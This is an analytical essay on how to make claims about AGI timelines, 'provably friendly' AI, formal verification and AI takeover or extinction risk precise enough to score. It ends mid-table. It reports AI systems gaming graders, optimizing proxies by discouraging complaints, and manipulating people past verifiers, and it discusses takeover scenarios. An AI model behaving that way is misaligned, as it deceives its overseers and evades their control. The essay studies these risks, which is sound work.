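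Legg's test has two stages. The AI first has to match typical human performance on every task in a suite of perhaps thousands. A team then spends a month or two, with full access to the system, looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot. The AI fails if they find one; otherwise, Legg would consider the system AGI for most practical purposes.

An independent evaluator could run this test if a company gave it access to the system. One good counterexample would be enough to establish a failure, but a pass would be more doubtful, since the team might have been too small or unimaginative to find one. The rules would also have to specify whether the date that counts is when the system is finished or when the team reaches its verdict. If a company finishes a system in November 2027 and the team searches until January 2028, that choice could determine whether Legg's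 forecast was right.

*Humanity's First Exam* resembles a small version of the second stage, because Kelly and colleagues looked for easy questions that models get wrong. Even the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, consistently failed about 2% of them. Whether this rules it out as minimal AGI depends on what Legg counts as a task. If counting objects in pictures is one task, the model may well match a typical person, but if every picture is a separate task, it fails.

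Marcus objects that Legg's standard is too low, because researchers used to assume that AGI meant more than beating ordinary people. Legg replies that a higher minimum would exclude many humans, whom everyone considers generally intelligent. He reserves "full AGI" for systems that can match the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and great symphonies. He expects this three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

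Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test that is closer to full AGI. The test is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expected AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years.

Physicists could judge the result, since they know what the correct equations look like. Making the test fair would be harder. Developers would have to remove every trace of later physics from the training data, including modern footnotes in old books. They would also have to avoid giving the answer away in their questions, and the AI would have to choose its own best answer, since developers could otherwise generate 100,000 theories and pick the one they recognize. The AI might fail only because too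 little text survives from before 1911 to train a good model. A pass would show extraordinary ability in physics, which Hassabis's definition requires, but it wouldn't show that the AI could also write a good novel.

The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". According to Lee, the report does not define AGI and explains the date only by the speed of progress. This is unusual for Benaich, who grades the report's predictions every year and had just counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. One of the three was that purchases by AI agents would reach 5% of large retailers' online sales. Agents did buy things, but not that much, so Benaich had to mark the prediction wrong.

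Nobody can grade "AGI 2027" in the same way. Benaich will presumably try, but he will have to choose a definition after seeing what happened, and readers who prefer another definition will have no reason to accept his grade.

### Should AGI have a fixed definition?

Lee criticizes the prediction but also offers a defense of it. The date of AGI's arrival depends largely on the definition, since AGI is decades away under a strict one like LEAP's and already here under a loose one. Leaving the term undefined could therefore be more honest than presenting one definition as correct.

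The researchers Musser interviewed in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* disagree about what AGI is, as well as where to put a threshold. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that AGI arrived with large language models, because generality is separate from skill. Early language models were general even though they were clumsy, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet to learn. A benchmark score would not settle this dispute, and a fixed definition might just hide it.

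Legg argues against worrying too much about defining AGI, because he proposed "artificial general intelligence" as the name of a field of study, and a field does not need a test for when it is finished. He expects the arguments to fade once AI can do so many things that people simply call it AGI. Fixed tests also go out of date, and ARC Prize plans to keep replacing its benchmarks as models improve.

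But Legg also thinks an earlier definition would have helped. People often tell him that AGI is 15 or 20 years away, and when he asks what they mean, he sometimes finds that they agree with him about what will happen and only use the word differently. A claim that AGI has arrived also can't be wrong if the term is undefined, so an executive can announce AGI whenever it suits the company.

A precise definition can still be a bad one. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, which an accountant could judge. They point out that the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent.

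The arguments for a loose definition are strongest when people use AGI to name a research goal, and weak once somebody predicts the year it will arrive. Benaich could still make "AGI 2027" gradable by adopting Legg's test or LEAP's conditions before the year begins. He would have to decide which kind of AGI he was predicting, because LEAP's conditions are probably harder to meet. They require AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals rather than match typical people.

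## Can "provably friendly" be made a testable claim?

Kruel also asked experts how important it was to make AI "provably friendly to us and our values (non-dangerous)" before trying to build AI capable of radical self-modification. Judging whether anyone had done this would require a definition of friendliness and a way to prove that a particular AI meets it. The word "non-dangerous" makes the definition less clear, because some AIs, such as a program that only plays chess, are non-dangerous but don't serve anyone's values.

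### How the experts replied

Pei Wang compared making an AI "provably friendly" to making an airplane "provably safe" or a baby "provably ethical". Wang argued that nobody can define the goal accurately, and that an AI that learns will be shaped by its experience as well as its design. In Wang's view, people might educate such an AI to be friendly, but they could not prove that it was, because "only mathematical conclusions can be proved".

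J. Storrs Hall compared the demand for provably friendly AI to forbidding births until parents can prove from a baby's DNA that the child will never sin. Hall favored ordinary testing and quality assurance. A LessWrong reader thought a fairer comparison was proof that someone isn't a sociopath, because an AI that occasionally lied but felt something like remorse would not be very worrying. The reader also claimed that DNA tests could already show this, which other readers doubted. Still, the reader's comparison replaced "never sins" with a narrower property that somebody might be able to define.

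Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who works on self-improving AI, raised a different problem in XiXiDu's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011). Once someone publishes a practical recipe for self-improving AI, users will give their copies many different goals, some of which will conflict with human goals. A proof about one AI would not restrain the others. Schmidhuber does use proof in his own design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful for its formally stated goal.

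Kruel had asked how important the proof was, but many experts replied about whether it was possible.

| Respondent | Is it important? | Is it possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Pei Wang | No direct answer | No, because nobody can define the goal |
| J. Storrs Hall | No direct answer | No, a "pipe dream" |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | No direct answer | Not for every AI, because users will choose other goals |
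| Peter Gacs | No direct answer | No, because people hand over decisions to machines gradually |
| Laurent Orseau | Quite important | Doubtful |
| Richard Loosemore | Absolutely essential | Yes, and not difficult |
| Eray Ozkural | Not very, for AI that only solves scientific problems | Only if the AI follows a rule of non-interference |
| William Uther | Worthwhile for a few researchers | No answer |

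Orseau and Loosemore both thought the problem important, but Orseau doubted that anyone could solve it, while Loosemore thought it easy. Orseau suggested "provably epsilon-friendly" as a better standard, meaning that the AI has at most a tiny probability, epsilon, of ever being unfriendly. This relaxes what must be proved but does not define "friendly".

### Kruel's defense of the vague wording

A LessWrong reader warned Kruel that researchers would not know what "provably friendly" meant. The reader didn't know either, despite reading several posts about it. Kruel answered that this didn't matter much, because "their interpretation of the question is the interesting part" and the important part was introducing the researchers to the concept. He thought they could all make sense of non-dangerous AI.

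This defense is reasonable if the aim is to learn how researchers think. If Kruel had asked about a specific theorem, Wang might never have explained why friendliness has no accurate definition, and Schmidhuber might not have mentioned other people's AI. Anyone hoping to persuade researchers to work on safety would want to know these objections.

But the defense works only when respondents reveal their interpretation. Uther's reply that the goal was worthwhile for a few researchers doesn't show what Uther thought the goal was. Some replies were also hasty. In XiXiDu's *Q&A with Stan Franklin on risks from AI* (2011), Franklin asked Kruel to warn readers that the answers were "strictly half-baked". Someone who forms an interpretation while answering a stranger's email may not hold it for long.

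Kruel's two purposes also conflicted, because introducing experts to an idea can change the opinions the interview is supposed to measure. One reader worried that a short, unsolicited email would give prominent researchers a bad first impression of the subject. Kruel could have asked experts what they took "provably friendly" to mean, then given them a definition and asked how important it was. He would have learned their interpretations and still been able to compare their answers about importance.

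### Two attempts to fix the question

In the final list in XiXiDu, Kruel replaced the question with one about how important it is to "research risks" from AI capable of radical self-modification before attempting to build it. Respondents no longer need to know what "friendly" means or whether anyone could prove that an AI is friendly.

In one group round, four people answered the old wording and four the new. Three of the four given the old wording discussed whether provable friendliness was possible. None of those given the new wording mentioned proof in their answers, which ranged from "not very important" (Monica Anderson) to "the key issue in the ethics of AI" (Kevin Korb).

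The new question is clearer, but the answers no longer show whether experts think proof should come before building, because a researcher could support a few years of research into risks and still think it absurd to wait for a proof. Kruel also kept the phrase "not provably non-dangerous" in the question about extinction, and Korb objected there that little is provable outside mathematics.

A reader suggested that Kruel split the original question in two. Kruel would first ask how likely it was that anyone could build such an AI. He would then ask respondents to suppose that building one would become possible in 100 years, and to say how important it would be to make it provably friendly by then.

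Suppose one expert sees a 10% chance of self-improving AI this century and a 50% chance that it would cause a disaster without a proof of safety. Another is certain that such AI will arrive but sees only a 5% chance of disaster. Both put the overall chance of disaster at 5%, so they might both call the problem "fairly important". The first would change their mind if AI progress sped up, and the second if somebody discovered a new way for AI to go wrong. Answers to the reader's version would reveal this difference.

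The reader had asked respondents to suppose that the AI could improve itself. Kruel objected that this hypothetical was leading, because nobody would call it unimportant to make a dangerous AI non-dangerous. But the reader hadn't asked them to suppose that the AI was dangerous, so someone who expects a self-improving AI to be harmless by default could still answer that proof is unimportant. The reader's proposal kept proof in the question but didn't define "provably friendly" any better than Kruel had.

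### What a safety proof consists of

The term "Friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began using it in the early 2000s for AI designed to benefit people and not harm them. Proof is especially attractive for AI that rewrites itself, because small risks add up. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, their chance of surviving 500 rewrites would be less than 1% (0.99⁵⁰⁰). A proof that every rewrite preserves the goals would remove this problem if its assumptions held.

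Any proof that an AI system is friendly has three parts: a formal specification, which is an exact mathematical statement of the property; a model of the system and whatever it interacts with; and a derivation showing step by step that the modeled system has the property.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents can write software and prove it correct, gives a small example about bank accounts. The specification requires that, for every possible account number and ledger, creating an account that does not yet exist in the ledger gives it a balance of zero. The model is the program itself, written in Lean, and the derivation is a proof that Lean accepts.

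A terrible program could still satisfy this specification. It could erase everyone else's money whenever a customer opens an account, because the rule covers only the new account. It could also report that every account already exists, so the rule would never apply. Ye and colleagues therefore use several specifications that constrain the same function in different ways.

Applying the same method to friendliness is much harder.

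| Part | New bank account | Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The balance starts at zero | An exact statement of what serves people and their values |
| Model | A short program | The AI, its hardware, its future versions and the people it affects |
| Derivation | A proof that Lean accepts | Nobody can begin without the other two parts |

Checking a proof is the easy part. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. People can therefore trust a proof they don't understand, even one from an AI they don't trust.

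Yudkowsky does not demand a proof of safety today. He and Nate Soares answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* on the website for If Anyone Builds It, their book about superintelligence. They think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the world works. Their example is rowhammer, a computer attack that changes a memory cell by rapidly switching the cells on either side, which disturbs it electrically. Someone might correctly derive from the computer's circuit diagram that a program cannot change that cell, because the diagram leaves out this disturbance.

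### Guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers still see proof as the way to control advanced AI. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose running powerful AI as "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. People would write the specifications with help from AI, and AI would write most of the code and proofs.

This proposal also addresses Schmidhuber's worry about other people's AI. Tegmark and Omohundro want makers of powerful chips to build hardware that runs only code that has the required proof. A user who downloaded a recipe for dangerous AI would then have nothing to run it on. The plan depends on every important manufacturer taking part, which a mathematical proof can't guarantee.

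Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier requirements than "don't drive humanity extinct", such as making it impossible to log into a computer without valid credentials. A judge could check whether someone had proved this, although the proof would not stop an attacker from tricking an employee into revealing a password.

Dalrymple and colleagues call their broader family of methods "guaranteed safe AI". It requires a safety specification, a "world model" that describes the effects of the AI's actions, and a verifier that checks the AI against the specification. Without a world model, a verifier can check only what an AI outputs, such as a recommended dose of medicine. To check what the dose does to a patient, it needs a model of the patient.

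They rank the options for each component by how much safety it would provide. Specifications range from none (level 0), through hand-written rules for limited properties (level 3), to a complete account of everything people might want in every context (level 7). "Friendly to us and our values" seems to mean close to level 7, while the login rule is at level 3. Two companies could therefore both say they had proved their AI safe while using specifications four levels apart.

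The guarantee can also be a probability, much as Orseau suggested. Suppose a proof shows that a system meets its specification for n steps according to a world model, and the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the probability of the system meeting the specification in reality is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.01%, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. A forecasting question should therefore specify the period the guarantee covers and the method used to estimate ε.

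Wang's comparison with airplanes supports this more modest kind of guarantee. Nobody proved that airplanes were safe before the Wright brothers flew, but regulators now demand strong evidence of safety before an airliner carries passengers. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example from civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later helped engineers cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade, even though they had no definition of everything that makes a bridge good for people.

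### Harm, the world and scale

Critics doubt that any of this will work for the most dangerous AI. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that "harm" is vague and that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on the person who receives it. A developer could use a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, but an AI strongly optimized to reduce complaints might do so by discouraging people from complaining.

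*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the approach, recommends specifying which situations a system must avoid instead of trying to define everything people value. For example, the operator of an electrical grid can set limits on voltage and temperature without a theory of human welfare. It also concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, because language is too open-ended. This is a large concession if the goal is friendliness, since today's AI does much of its good and harm to people through conversation.

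Another objection concerns the world model. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission will fail. If half of missions fail, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

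Supporters reply that a model can be useful without being exact. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof that relies on this will hold whether the temperature is 20 or 49. A model of human behavior can include everything a person might do, and the verifier can check that the system is safe in every case. But the more possibilities the model includes, the less anyone can prove. If the model allows a person to do anything with a kitchen knife, nobody can prove that a household robot can safely hand over the knife.

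The most concrete dispute is about DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines to require a proof that a sequence is safe before making it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimated that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson points out that researchers in 2022 could simulate a very simple cell for only 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

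The defense of guaranteed safe AI replies that we could prove a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, without simulating a body. This is a much smaller problem, though science cannot yet solve it reliably. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells. As Dickson notes, a sequence could do harm in other ways, such as when someone inserts it into a cell with a gene-editing tool. "Cannot enter a human cell unaided" is a better specification than "harmless" because scientists can test it, but it has a proxy gap in both directions.

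Scale is the main obstacle to proving anything about the AI itself. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for existing tools to verify usefully. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree, and expect AI systems that carry proofs to be mostly conventional software. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which researchers trained a neural network to add numbers, automatically extracted its method as Python code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that conventional software can compete with neural networks at the tasks they do best. The addition example is weak evidence against that doubt, because programmers could already write a correct adding program.

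A developer can avoid the problem by checking an AI's proposed actions instead of its internal workings. For example, a complex AI could run a chemical plant as long as a verifier confirms that a simple backup controller could still bring the plant back to safety after the AI's next few actions. Otherwise, the backup takes over. This works only if the verifier can detect dangerous actions. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. The verifier has no measure of manipulation comparable to a pressure reading from a tank.

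### What people and AI have proved so far

AI has become much better at writing derivations. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that the AI system Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026 is 85 times as long.

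Software is harder in some ways, because an agent has to write a program as well as prove it correct. Ye and colleagues gave AI agents 43 projects with 2,705 specifications. The best agent wrote and fully verified 27 of the projects. Agents sometimes made the work easier by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. This is acceptable if the specifications cover everything the user cares about, but if they omit speed, for example, the simpler program might be much slower.

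The specifications contained mistakes too. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, or that the example program violated it, and these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Proof can therefore help find contradictions in a specification, but it can't show that a consistent specification omits something people want.

*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes a way to avoid writing a new specification. AI agents produced faster versions of existing programs, along with proof that the old and new versions were equivalent. The original program serves as the specification, so the new version reproduces any wrong results the original gives. Using this method for friendliness would require already having a friendly AI to copy.

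Verification of neural networks has also progressed, but only for narrow properties. A typical one is robustness, meaning that small changes to an input cannot change the network's decision. Suppose a tiny network calculates 2x − y and answers "yes" if the result is positive. If x is between 1 and 1.1 and y is between 0.5 and 0.6, the result must be between 1.4 and 1.7, so the answer is always "yes". Verification tools pass such ranges through a network layer by layer. The ranges tend to widen with each layer, and in a large network they can become too wide to prove anything.

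In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) brought this kind of reasoning into Lean, where developers can define a network, run it and check proofs about it. They also proved that the standard method for calculating how a network's parameters affect its output is correct for the networks their system supports. Their main concern is that developers often prove a property of one version of a network and deploy another. For example, converting a network to a different file format for verification may slightly change its behavior.

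Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. George and colleagues can reason about rounded numbers, but they do not verify all the code that runs on graphics chips, and they label the unverified parts as assumptions. Even a valid proof that an image classifier ignores small changes to a picture would be far from a proof that an AI is friendly.

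### A safety question that a proof could settle

A forecaster who wants a clear outcome can ask about one property of one system. Suppose a company sells an AI bookkeeping assistant called BookBot, which can request payments from a customer's bank account. A short conventional program, the gate, releases or blocks each request. The forecaster could then ask, "Will anyone publish a proof by the end of 2027 that BookBot's gate enforces its daily spending limit?"

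| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| System | Version 1.0 of the gate's published source code |
| Property | For every possible series of requests, the gate releases at most $1,000 a day in payments without the owner's digital signature, and it releases every payment that has one |
| Assumptions | All payments go through the gate, nobody can forge a signature, the clock is right, and the computer runs the code as written |
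| Judge and evidence | Lean accepts the proof, and two reviewers named in the question confirm that it covers this code and property and uses no other assumptions |
| Date | The day the proof is public |

The proof of the spending limit is short. Each day, the gate keeps a total, *T*, of the unsigned payments it has released, starting from zero. When BookBot requests an unsigned payment of *a* dollars, the gate releases it only if *T* + *a* is at most 1,000, and then adds *a* to *T*. Since *T* starts below the limit and no payment can take it above, it stays within the limit after any number of requests. This is true whatever BookBot requests, so the proof requires nothing about its neural network.

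The specification should count only outgoing money. If the gate treated a refund as a negative payment, BookBot could send $1,000, record a $500 refund and send another $500. The net total would never exceed $1,000, but $1,500 would have left the account. The specification also needs the requirement to release signed payments, because otherwise a gate that blocked everything would pass. Orseau made a similar point when he told Kruel that "a provably friendly AI is a dead AI".

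The list of assumptions prevents a different kind of cheating. Without it, someone could assume that BookBot never requests more than $1,000 a day and prove the limit in one line. Ye and colleagues' automatic grader rejects proofs that rely on unapproved assumptions for the same reason.

The clairvoyant could easily answer this question, but because the proof is so simple, the forecast would depend mostly on whether anyone bothers to publish it, as with Metaculus's Atari test. Even with a perfect gate, BookBot could pay a fraudster $900 a day, or $328,500 a year. Ruling out worse behavior would require much more.

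| Stronger claim about BookBot | What a proof would also need |
|---|---|
| It never sends unsigned payments to fraudsters | A reliable way to identify fraudsters |
| It never misleads the owner into signing | A model of how its messages affect the owner's beliefs |
| It never leaves the owner worse off | A definition of "worse off", and a model of what would have happened otherwise |
| It is friendly to people and their values | A specification of those values, including what to do when they conflict, and a model of everyone BookBot could affect |

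A forecaster could reasonably give a 95% chance that someone will prove the spending limit and almost no chance that anyone will prove the claim in the last row. Reporting the first forecast as the chance of "provably safe AI" would be seriously misleading.

An interviewer could still use the narrow property to ask Kruel's question of whether proof should come before building. Experts could say whether the company should have to publish the proof before it sells BookBot. Someone who shares Hall's view might answer that ordinary testing is enough for a spending limit, while someone with Schmidhuber's worry might point out that a rival could sell an assistant with no gate. They would be discussing the same proof even though they disagreed about the policy.

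## Extinction, takeover and "low risk": defining safety by outcomes

Researchers can avoid defining "friendly" by naming a harm and asking how likely it is. Kruel did this in his final question, where he asked for the probability of human extinction from self-modifying AI that is "not provably non-dangerous, if that is even possible".

Extinction is a clear outcome, but Kruel's condition is unclear. Nobody has proved any capable AI harmless to people and their values, so "not provably non-dangerous" excludes almost no AI. Kruel also set no deadline, so an extinction in the year 3000 would count.

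Pei Wang refused to give a number because he thought "probability" would lose its mathematical meaning here. He asked which discovery had ever been provably non-dangerous, since physics, chemistry and biology had all opened known routes to extinction. Kruel had asked for the chance of extinction if people built such an AI. Paul Cohen answered "near zero", but he may have been factoring in the chance that nobody would build it, since he had just said that human-level reasoning was still well beyond researchers' grasp. Suppose an expert sees a 2% chance that anyone will build the AI this century and a 30% chance that it would then kill everyone. The answer to Kruel's question is 30%, but the expert might call the overall risk of 0.6% "near zero".

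Respondents also had to decide what counts as extinction by AI. J. Storrs Hall thought it could happen if a military built AI into a doomsday device and another military called its bluff. William Uther, who received an earlier version of the question about "badly done AI", asked where the blame lies when something goes wrong with a tool. Judges might disagree about whether to blame the AI or the generals in Hall's scenario.

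One LessWrong reader complained that the experts treated very bad events, such as nuclear war, as if they were extinction. Another replied that some people consider the death of half of humanity comparably bad. Later surveys mostly asked about harms broader than extinction, which raised the problem of deciding how bad an outcome must be to count as "very bad".

### "Extremely bad" outcomes

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume HLMI (professions) would exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 24% to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good", 17% to "more or less neutral", 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

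The average for existential catastrophe was 24% among people at the AGI conferences and 18% at the philosophy conference, but 8% among the most cited authors and 6% in the Greek AI association. Weighting the four groups equally would have given an overall figure of 14%. Bostrom uses "existential catastrophe" for any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, even if people survive, but a respondent who had not read his work might have taken it to mean extinction.

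AI Impacts used a similar five-way question for HLMI (tasks), but described the worst outcome as "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It also asked each respondent one of three direct questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues report the 2023 results.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
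|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming HLMI (tasks) exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Compared with the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations, these medians hardly differ. The only one that differs is the median for losing control of AI, which is higher than the median for disempowerment by any route. It should be no higher, because losing control is only one way for AI to disempower humanity (a dictator could also do it with perfectly obedient AI). Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

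The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates how much the answers differed, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across the three direct questions, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents answered 10% or more. Once that share passes half, the median jumps to 10%, even if only a few people have changed their answers.

The averages show a larger effect of wording than the medians do. Nearly all the researchers answered both the five-way question and one of the direct ones, yet they gave "extremely bad" outcomes an average probability of 9% and extinction or disempowerment averages of 14% to 19%. This makes little sense, because permanent disempowerment is presumably extremely bad, and the five-way question even assumed that HLMI would exist. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have reminded people of the good ones.

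### Does 5% mean 5%?

The steady medians are weak evidence that researchers' opinions are steady. Researchers could have a settled view, or they could be choosing 5% because it is a convenient number for a risk that seems small but worth taking seriously. Between 2022 and 2023, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5%, but the average fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

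Some critics suspect that respondents who write "5%" mean something far smaller. In a separate 2023 study, college graduates gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when researchers first showed them the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1% if rounding to a whole number. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they meant their answers literally while everyone who answered 5% meant a minuscule risk. People who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. AI Impacts adds that nobody seems to have replicated the million-fold effect and that the lower answers would not necessarily be more accurate.

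This is a good answer to the claim that people who say 5% really mean one in a million, but it doesn't show that respondents could tell a 5% risk from a 2% or 8% one. AI Impacts also found that people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject gave the same 5% median as the whole sample. It uses this as evidence that worried researchers did not distort the survey by replying more often, and that evidence is strong. But the medians would also match if respondents shared a default number. AI Impacts could check this by asking the same people again a few months later, with half of them answering in the "1 in X" format.

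AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows which disasters respondents had in mind. Some mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments, and AI Impacts suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the total. A headline that gives "5%" as the risk of extinction is therefore misleading.

### Counting deaths

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament replaced such phrases with numbers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on risks such as nuclear war, disease and AI. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity (now over 800 million people) within five years. Extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

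| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

(The experts in the last two rows are specialists in AI.)

Participants had incentives to persuade each other and exchanged millions of words over several months, but at the end the specialists still gave AI extinction about eight times the probability that the superforecasters did. Both groups worked from the same death toll and deadline, so vague wording explains little of this gap. In both groups, the median for extinction was roughly a fifth to a quarter of the median for catastrophe. They disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people, and much less about how likely such a disaster would be to kill everyone.

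A death count doesn't establish what caused the deaths. If terrorists release a virus they designed with AI's help, the disaster could count as biological, AI-caused or both. A death count also excludes futures in which people stay alive but lose control of the world. AI Impacts deliberately included such futures because it considers them effectively the end of humanity.

### A question nobody would survive to score

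Metaculus forecasters put the chance of human extinction within five years after AGI at 1%. This is lower than the AI Impacts medians but not comparable to them, because the Metaculus question covers only five years, leaves out disempowerment, and starts counting only when a definition of AGI is met. If that definition is the strong one, which requires a robot to assemble a toy Ferrari, and AI killed everyone before meeting that requirement, the five-year period would never have started.

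Scoring is a worse problem. Suppose a forecaster believes that the risk of extinction is 10%. The forecast can only be scored if people survive, and in that case an honest forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01, while a forecast of 0% gets a perfect 0. Honesty can therefore only worsen the forecaster's score, and this is also true for someone who believes the risk is 90%, though many people surely answer honestly anyway.

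The persuasion tournament partly avoided this through a form of intersubjective resolution: it also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, which the organizers could score immediately. People who do well at this also tend to forecast short-range events well, but it is unclear whether that extends to events decades away. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how high others would put the long-range risk, but the others may still have been wrong about AI.

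### "A high risk of an AI takeover"

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He opened them by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the worry arises because training rewards AI for high scores instead of for helping people, and AI is learning to game the grading.

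Christiano defined a takeover as an event in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, but did not make deaths part of the definition.

This event overlaps only partly with the ones in the surveys.

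| What happens | Catastrophe (tournament) | Extinction or disempowerment (AI Impacts) | Takeover (Christiano) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rules permanently and nobody dies | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI rules for ten years, nobody dies, and people regain control | No | No | Probably |
| Terrorists use AI to make a virus that kills a billion people, and governments recover | Yes | No | No |
| AI takes control and kills all but 3,000 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

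Christiano said it was hard to put a figure on "high". If development continues as fast as possible, he put the risk within three years at "something like a coin flip", though he hoped the true risk was lower because governments might slow development. A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

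These statements are consistent, even though a steady risk of 10% a year comes to 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³) and a 50% risk over three years implies about 21% a year. The higher figure assumes the fastest possible development, and Christiano also said that much of the three-year risk comes later in the period.

Summaries of the two appearances are less careful. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) turns a comparison, that the risk is closer to 10% than to 1%, into an estimate. By ratio, any risk above about 3.2% is closer to 10% than to 1%. "Next year" could also mean the calendar year 2027. The subtitle of Wells's article, "AI will probably kill most of us", is stronger still. If the chance of a takeover is 50%, and the chance that many people die in one is 60%, the chance of both is 30%, which is too low for "probably", and "many" need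 not mean "most". Christiano did say that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely cause can have a probability well below 50%. Heart disease is the leading cause of death in the United States and accounts for about a fifth of deaths.

Patel's title describes another event. It says we could be 12 months away from AIs "that can overthrow the government", though such an AI might never try. Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would exist within a year if nobody slowed down.

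Christiano's definition would be hard for a judge to apply, because it depends on what would happen if somebody tried to stop the AI. If nobody tries, the newspapers might report nothing unusual. A scorable version would need a visible event, such as AI systems keeping control of a national power grid or army for 30 days against the government's orders. It would also need a deadline (November 9, 2029, if the three years start with the first lecture), a rule for what counts as development "as fast as possible", and somebody who is still free to publish the verdict. If governments slow AI down, the coin-flip forecast should be void, and Christiano would need a second forecast for that case.

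### "Low" risk from one company's models

AI companies make the opposite kind of claim about their own products. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low". The previous report had rated it "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the change in wording doesn't show how much the risk had grown.

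| Part of the claim | Christiano's lecture | Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | AI systems call the shots and nobody can stop them | Catastrophic harm from misaligned models |
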